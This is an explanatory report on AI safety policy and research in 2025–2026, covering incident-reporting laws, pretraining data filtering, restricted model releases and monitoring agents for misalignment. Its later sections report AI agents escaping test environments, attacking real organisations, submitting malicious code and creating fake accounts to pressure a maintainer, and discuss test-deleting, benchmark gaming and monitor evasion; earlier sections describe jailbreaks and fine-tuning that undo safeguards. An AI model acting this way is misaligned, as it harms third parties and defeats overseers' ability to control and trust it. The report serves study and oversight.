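Governments have begun to require some of this work. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The act also contains a duty to monitor high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, after they go on sale.

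A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, separate from the one on marking content, asks companies to keep collecting information about a model's risks after release. It also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident. A company has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

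Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) fulfils a different duty. The Digital Services Act requires online services to regularly publish figures on how they moderate content, whether or not a serious incident has occurred.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The biggest companies must also publish how they identify and respond to such incidents.

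Neither law requires developers to read every conversation, but both rely heavily on what companies discover themselves. A company that monitors its users closely may therefore have more to report than a careless competitor.

The laws also differ in what they cover. If the EU code's deadlines had applied to the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic would probably have had to file a first report within five days of learning that Claude was involved, halfway through its investigation. California's definition covers catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and some cases of stolen model weights or a developer losing control of a model. The campaign had no known consequences of that kind, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report it in California.

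## Open-weight models trained without dangerous material, 2025–2026

Screening and bans like Anthropic's depend on requests passing through the developer's computers, so they do not protect an open-weight model that people run themselves. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests puts a safeguard in the weights, but a user can remove it with brief fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) explains that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid earlier protections of this kind. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a small batch of text. The model still has the dangerous knowledge, so the user only has to undo its training to refuse.

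Data checks matter more for open models than for hosted ones, because users have to teach a model anything it never learned. OpenAI filtered the training images for DALL·E 2, a hosted model, to keep it from drawing violent and sexual pictures. Newer filters are meant to keep a model from gaining dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, even when someone later tries to teach it.

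### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, built a two-stage filter. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents about potentially dangerous biology, then searched the training data for these terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to be flagged and went straight into the training set.

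The rest went to a small classifier, which evaluated the whole text. A word search cannot distinguish a hospital leaflet about a pathogen from a paper on making the pathogen more infectious, but it needs very little computing power. The classifier used 0.83% of the computing power needed to train a model. If it had processed every document instead of about one in twelve, it would have used roughly 10%, assuming documents of similar length. Anthropic's probe saves computing power in the same way.

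The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model learned from unfiltered data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter used the classifier in the final phase and discarded 5% of documents in that phase.

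What the models had lost was hard to measure because the usual test, WMDP-Bio, can be partly answered without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four choices scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

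The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside biology. The researchers do not claim the same for biology. The strict filter discards every document with two words like "pathogen", including some ordinary medical text, so it might be a poor choice for a model meant for doctors. WMDP-Bio tests related factual knowledge, not whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

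### How long the ignorance lasts

To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best post-training methods. They also still lacked the dangerous knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the other methods. Companies often fine-tune open models for their own work and could remove such safeguards without meaning to.

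Stephen Casper, one of the lead researchers, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim was too strong, because the further training tested used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the safeguard in a protein model would cost less than $100. Their four fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and a single thorough attack would need close to 10 hours of one chip's time, or about $50 at $5 an hour.

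The number of steps therefore makes the protection sound stronger than it is. But the estimate leaves out the cost of finding suitable texts, and some attackers wouldn't know how to fine-tune a language model. For them, assembling the right few thousand papers could be a bigger obstacle than the price of the chips. Filtering probably deters novices much more than it deters trained biologists who have a programmer's help.

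### When the answer is in the prompt

A model can also use knowledge it never learned if a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well.

This may not matter much if the user has to find the paper, since they could read it themselves. It matters more if the model can search the web, compare 50 papers and work out which method fits the user's equipment. Filtering training data will therefore probably protect less as models get better at researching on their own.

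The researchers added a second safeguard called circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text but is meant to preserve it on harmless text. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using dangerous information, even when the prompt contained the answer.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 16 example questions and answers | Some protection | More protection | Most protection |
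| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Strong protection | Wears off much sooner | As strong as filtering, perhaps slightly stronger |
| Passage containing the answer | No protection | Protection | Protection |
| Fine-tuning and a passage together | No protection | No protection | No protection |

The combination is a good example of defence in depth, because each safeguard protects against an attack that the other handles badly. But the last row matters most for open weights, because an attacker who can fine-tune a model can also paste a paper into the prompt, and no combination of safeguards withstood both.

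The researchers also mixed false information about dangerous biology into the training data, hoping this would make a model even harder to retrain than one that simply lacked the information. This gave no clear benefit, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

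### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skill of hacking

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to remove a different capability from a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights in November. According to Moonshot's account, summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model had got steadily better at exploiting software faults as training continued. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general programming material.

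Moonshot tested the result on recently disclosed faults in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received a program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Moonshot also tested a version trained without the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

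| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 percentage points with the security material left in and by 48 points with it removed. Removing it therefore prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

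The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed in three attempts, from 9.5% to 19%. But hackers, like jailbreakers, can try again. If attempts were independent and all tasks equally hard, the released model would solve about 94% of tasks in five attempts, compared with the 90.5% that the unrestricted version solved in three.

Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 17, 18 and 19), so the test may have had only 21 tasks, or a small multiple of that. With 21, the removal would have changed the result on just two tasks. The comparison is too imprecise to show much more than that the effect was modest.

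One would expect a modest effect for this skill. To exploit or fix a fault, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input and test ideas until one works. A model that practises on thousands of ordinary programming tasks will learn most of this without seeing a document about hacking. By contrast, no amount of general chemistry would let a model deduce how a particular virus spreads.

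Still, Moonshot's experiment doesn't rule out filtering as a way to limit hacking ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Whatever K3 had already learned about security was still in the weights, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began. A fairer test would train a programming model from scratch without security material, but this would be very expensive at K3.1 Pro's size of nearly 3 trillion parameters.

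K3's 33% was also an unsafe starting point. TechInformed reported that British and American government testers put K3 in a simulated company network and concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended businesses by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", though it did not promise a harmless model. It also argued that open models help organisations find faults in their own software, including old programs that nobody else checks. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro was behind the best closed models and slightly behind DeepSeek's open model.

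OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared each version of GPT-2 with the version people could already download. The comparison with DeepSeek's model is fair because an attacker could use that model instead, but the comparison with closed models is weaker. Two equally capable models pose different risks if only one has a working monitor.

AISI's independent evaluation, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that K3.1 Pro did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. AISI did not have the version trained without the removal, so its test could not measure how much the removal helped, but it showed that plenty of skill remained.

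### Protein models without viruses

Filtering seems more promising for biology than for hacking, and developers of specialised biological models already rely on it. The training data for Evo 2, which learns from DNA, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Such models are usually open-weight, and they are small enough for many laboratories to alter.

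In a 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested the idea on ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns from words. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

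Filtering had a greater effect on larger models' predictions about viral proteins. The correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in these proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071, or 36% as much, for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

The drop varied widely between virus families, however. In the largest model, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A filter can therefore meet its target on average and still make little difference for a virus that worries people. The results for individual families are rough, since each comes from a handful of experiments.

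The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had left out, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on a single chip and cost $47 to $79. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the method as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". AISI notes that some developers have cited filtering as a reason they can safely publish weights. The protein results make that a weak argument unless something else keeps people from retraining the model.

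The cost of restoring a model rose with its size. At the same prices, a model with 650 million parameters cost about $15 to restore, and one between four and five times as large cost roughly three to five times as much. If that pattern continued, a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost around $8,000, which would discourage a curious student but not a well-funded group. This figure is a guess, because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

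Attackers may not need the missing sequences. The AI company Scale, which worked with Princeton University and others on a separate study, reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered models such as Evo 2, and that common techniques can recover it. A model may learn something about viruses from related material that the filter allowed.

Maiwald and colleagues did find some evidence that limiting access to data could help. When they removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that the models needed sequences from a family to perform well on it. If a laboratory kept new data on a dangerous virus private, models trained without it would probably stay weak on that virus. This would come too late for most known viruses, whose protein sequences are already public. The researchers conclude that filtering may have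 to be combined with controls on who gets the model or the data.

### Whether a model should see some harmful text

Some researchers argue that removing harmful text from training data can make a model harder to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li and colleagues trained language models with about a billion parameters on ordinary web pages mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text at first, but after the researchers applied methods for reducing toxicity, these models balanced clean language and general ability better than models trained only on the web pages.

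Their explanation concerns how a model represents toxicity internally. One correction method identifies the pattern of activity that distinguishes toxic from harmless text, then pushes the model's activity in the opposite direction while it writes. A model trained on many insults tends to develop a clear, separate pattern for them. In a model trained on few, the pattern overlaps with others, so suppressing it also disrupts abilities the developer wants to keep, such as discussing an argument between two people.

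This is reasonable evidence about offensive language, though it comes from small models. OpenAI made a similar choice for practical reasons when it loosened DALL·E 3's image filters and relied more on later checks. A chatbot that moderates a forum also needs examples of insults to learn to recognise them.

The finding doesn't carry over easily to weapons. Anybody can write an insult, so keeping a model ignorant of insults protects nobody. The developer wants the model to avoid insults in ordinary use, and most users want the same, so they have no reason to undo the correction. With a biological weapon, the model could give a malicious user knowledge they lack. That user has a strong reason to undo a correction, and can do so when the weights are open.

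The evidence for filtering training data is strongest for specialised knowledge, such as the biology in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering removed the knowledge and its effect lasted longer than that of any correction made after training. The evidence is weak for hacking, at least when a developer filters only the later stages of training. The evidence for leaving harmful material in the training data covers toxic language and gives no reason to keep dangerous virology. A developer could reasonably keep abusive forum posts and remove papers on making viruses more infectious.

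## The restricted release of the strongest models, 2026

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro although the model was still good at hacking. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the weights of their strongest models private and chose who could use the models, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. From June 2026, the US government took part in that choice. The government calls the arrangement voluntary, but Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system, in which companies need the government's permission in practice though no law requires it.

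### From Mythos Preview to GPT-5.6

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

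Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have the same ability, so it gave defenders access first. It admitted 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. On 2 June it added 150 organisations, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

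On the same day, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It tells several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The agencies had 60 days to set this up, and the first dispute began ten days after the order was signed.

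On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that blocked much security work. A few Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

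Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same code.

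Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models was the right test, but the software flaws in the report were simple, so the weaker models' success on them doesn't show what the same technique would have got from Fable 5 on harder software. The account also comes from a company arguing for its product's return. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the department's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

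Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, he justified this by saying that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

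OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said only that the company had informed the government of their participation. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

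### A licence without published rules

Conner, of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, made the case for the term "licensing" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argued that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the government set the standard for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public gets it. The export controls on Anthropic then became an implicit threat to any company that might decline a "voluntary" request.

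The government can point to a clause in its order that rules out reading the section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The order also presents the framework as cooperation between government and industry to protect computer systems without burdensome regulation. OpenAI's explanation partly fits this. The company disliked the process and did not want it to become the long-term default, but it regarded a limited start as the fastest route to a wide release.

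Two companies' experience over one month is little evidence of a system, but Conner's reading explains their behaviour better than the word "voluntary" does. Two weeks after seeing its main competitor, Anthropic, lose two products overnight, OpenAI agreed to a limit it had not planned. After getting the products back, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, although it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

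In some ways, companies would be better off with an ordinary licence, because applicants can usually read the criteria, get reasons for the decision and appeal against it. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical details of the NSA's test should stay secret, but argues that the government should at least disclose which kinds of ability make a model "covered" and how much evidence the NSA needs.

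The legal basis for the June order to Anthropic is also uncertain. Export controls require permission to send sensitive technology abroad or, in some cases, to share it with a foreigner inside the country. According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that the law fits poorly, because a model's dangerous answers do not exist until someone asks for them, and because the department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The government could have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items instead, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

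Most of the critics accept that the government should have some power. Anthropic supports letting it block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair procedure. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure and court review. Without these, a president could secretly give one political party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other. No evidence suggests that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

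### How an organisation gets access

In April, Anthropic selected the organisations itself. Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply through its Cyber Verification Program, which covers the newer Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
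| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Admission changes what the classifiers block, so a request to write a working exploit might fail on an ordinary account but succeed on one with Red Team Access. The safeguards for other subjects, such as biology, stay the same. Every tier prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage and several other uses.

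An individual applying for Defense Access has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. The higher tiers require evidence of past work. A small company that tests its clients' security can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its services publicly, employs two testers with recognised certificates and can supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. At first, it may use the model only on its own systems. It needs separate approval to use the model for client work, and clients usually receive finished reports without using the model themselves.

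These documents show who applicants are and what they have done before, but not what they will do once approved, so Anthropic also stores users' data by default to look for misuse. Some organisations are exempt from this for internal work, which leaves Anthropic with less to check. Somebody could also steal an approved account, so Anthropic requires extra login security and, where it still allows API keys, makes them expire within seven days.

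Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides those applications. It can withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### What changed since GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The announcements are similar, but the two periods differ on the points that matter for judging a decision to restrict a model's release.

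| | GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019–2022 | Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Cheap fake news, spam and phishing | Break-ins through flaws that nobody has fixed |
| Evidence | Samples of text, later surveys and records of misuse | Software flaws the model had found; for the June withdrawal, a reported bypass |
| Who decided | OpenAI | The developers and, from June, the US government |
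| Who could appeal | Customers depended on OpenAI's own review | Refused applicants can ask Anthropic again; the June order gives developers no enforceable rights |

The evidence for restricting Mythos Preview was much stronger than the evidence for withholding GPT-2. OpenBSD's maintainers could confirm the flaw in their software and patch it, but in February 2019 nobody could check whether GPT-2 would flood the internet with propaganda. The flaws Mythos Preview found showed that it could perform a necessary step in a serious attack, and OpenAI did not know that GPT-2 could do anything comparable. Nobody can tell from the flaws how many attackers would have used Mythos Preview or how much damage they would have done.

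The evidence for withdrawing Fable 5 was weaker, at least as Anthropic describes it. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker can make the same request just to learn what the flaws are. A classifier that blocked every such request would make the model much less useful to honest programmers.

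Anthropic has proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. It might score higher on ease of use because the request was so ordinary. A common scale could have made the June dispute between Anthropic and the Commerce Department more precise, though the companies drafting the scale will also be judged by it on their own products.

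### Defenders first, but which defenders?

Early access is useful because defenders need more time than attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write and test a patch, and get millions of people to install it. If both sides receive a powerful model on the same day, the attacker may finish first. Mythos Preview's first users had nine weeks before the public got Fable 5, and any flaw they fixed in that time stays fixed even if criminals later get an equally good model.

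The argument is strongest for organisations that maintain widely shared software. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix the Linux kernel, they protect everyone who installs the update, including people who never had access to Mythos. A bank that finds a flaw in its own payment system mostly protects itself and its customers. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, may also gain an advantage over competitors without access.

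In spring 2026, Anthropic largely decided whose security came first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for access. A large bank can afford such lobbying more easily than a rural hospital, which may run older software and have nobody to fix it. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced another $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects. The executive order directs the government to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

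The export controls instead excluded people by nationality, which is a poor test of intent. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries. If Anthropic had been able to tell Americans from foreigners, the ban would have stopped a Canadian engineer from using the model to repair an American company's software, but an American criminal could have kept using it. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that other models with similar hacking skills faced no such controls, so the ban took a tool away from defenders while attackers could still use those models.

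*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the broader concern that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics. The objection applies more strongly to a secret list of trusted partners than to Anthropic's tiers, whose conditions anyone can read. But publishing the conditions only partly answers it, because the public had no say in them either.

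### How long a restriction lasts

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on the same model, so the separation between them depended on classifiers. A user with a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 could have reached much of what Anthropic reserved for vetted partners, without any identity check. Testers had found no such jailbreak by the end of June, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will. Its access rules therefore depend on how well the classifiers work, a problem OpenAI did not have in 2019 when it kept the full GPT-2 on its own computers.

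Rival models also limit how long a restriction is effective. About five months after Mythos 5 first appeared, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which let anyone with enough computing power run a model of roughly the same standard without applying for access. The restriction still gave defenders those months, and Anthropic's filters still make hacking harder for people who use Claude because they cannot run so large a model themselves. But a company that restricts a model should expect to delay wider access to similar capabilities by only months, and should judge the policy by how much defenders repair in that time.

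Attackers might be able to rebuild specialised tools themselves instead of waiting for a rival developer to release them. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild restricted biological tools from published papers. A laboratory can vet everyone who asks for its software, but anyone who reads its paper can learn the method. If an agent can turn the paper into a working program, vetting mainly stops people who lack such an agent or the data the program needs. Laboratories would then have to consider also restricting data or details of the method, which would make it harder for other scientists to check the work.

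### Models that stay inside the company

The most restrictive option is to give outsiders no access. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

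Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it and makes it harder for competitors to copy its answers. It helps much less if the model is hard to control, because the company's own staff would still use it, perhaps to build the next one. Anthropic similarly said in its response that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company also said it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

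An internal-only policy would also worsen the dispute over unequal access. In April, about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview to repair their software. If a model were kept internal, only its developer could use it this way, and everyone else would depend on the developer to share what it found. The model's faults might also go unnoticed without outside researchers testing it or customers reporting problems.

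The June order fits this situation poorly. Developers can ask the government to assess a model still under development, but the 30 days of government access come before a planned release to trusted partners. If a company never plans to release a model, that period has no start date.

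## METR's review of Anthropic and the monitoring of the model itself, 2026

AI developers use their own agents internally to write code and run experiments, and a misaligned agent could do damage even without a malicious user. Developers have therefore begun to monitor their agents for misalignment, much as they monitor customers for misuse. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their agents, ran a pilot assessment of this risk with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the assessment.

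If monitoring raises an alarm about a dishonest customer, a company can ban that customer. If the alarm is about the company's own agent, stopping the session is not enough, because every other copy of the model has the same weights and may do the same thing in the same situation. The company then has to restrict or retrain a model that its staff may depend on.

### Actions, reasoning and internal signals

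Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a slow set of software tests, and the agent deletes the slowest ones. A reviewer could see the deletion in a log of the agent's actions. The agent's written reasoning might show whether it deleted the tests because they looked obsolete or just because that was the easiest way to meet the target. Researchers can also examine the model's internal computations for evidence, such as signs that the model is treating the situation as an evaluation.

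A model's actions are the firmest evidence, but a single action can look harmless, and an action log may reveal a problem only after the damage is done. The model's written reasoning can give earlier warning, but it may not fully explain what leads to the action. Internal signals do not depend on what the model writes, but they are harder to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically have one advanced AI agent review another's actions and reasoning.

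Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and reviews of code changes. Checking afterwards may be enough if an agent has made a bad change to a program, because someone can undo it, but it is much less useful if the agent has sent the model's weights to a stranger.

### Why training against a monitor can make it less informative

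A developer that catches an agent cheating will want to train the model not to cheat, and the monitor's alarms are a convenient training signal. Suppose an agent cheats on 100 of 10,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90 of those cases. The developer penalises the model in training whenever the alarm sounds, and on the next 10,000 tasks the monitor raises only 9 alarms.

The model may now cheat on 10 tasks, with the monitor still catching 90% of them, or it may still cheat on 100 tasks, with the monitor catching only 9%. Training rewards both outcomes equally because it penalises alarms, not cheating itself, and each outcome produces nine alarms. To tell them apart, the developer needs evidence that wasn't used in training, such as a second monitor or a random sample of tasks that people check by hand. Keeping that evidence out of training means giving up a chance to correct the faults it reveals.

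The same problem affects published safety tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training just taught their models to game alignment benchmarks. Written reasoning is especially vulnerable, because a model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a section on how the company exposed its models' reasoning to this grading pressure "quite a lot".

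### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Claude had been taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, with its usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

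Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts of sessions in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

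Reading all 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take a person about 400 years of full-time work, so Anthropic almost certainly had to use a model. The clean result therefore depends partly on Claude's judgement of Claude's behaviour. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, although Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, which is a poor result for whatever monitoring was in place at the time.

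The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident in its own tests that July. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and this time had deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

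In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, Anthropic described its incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. The configuration error explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why it attacked what it found there, and it cannot explain the British incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) more convincingly attributes the incidents to a security failure combined with two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

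A more charitable explanation is that the models honestly mistook real targets for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for the UK institute by recreating the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

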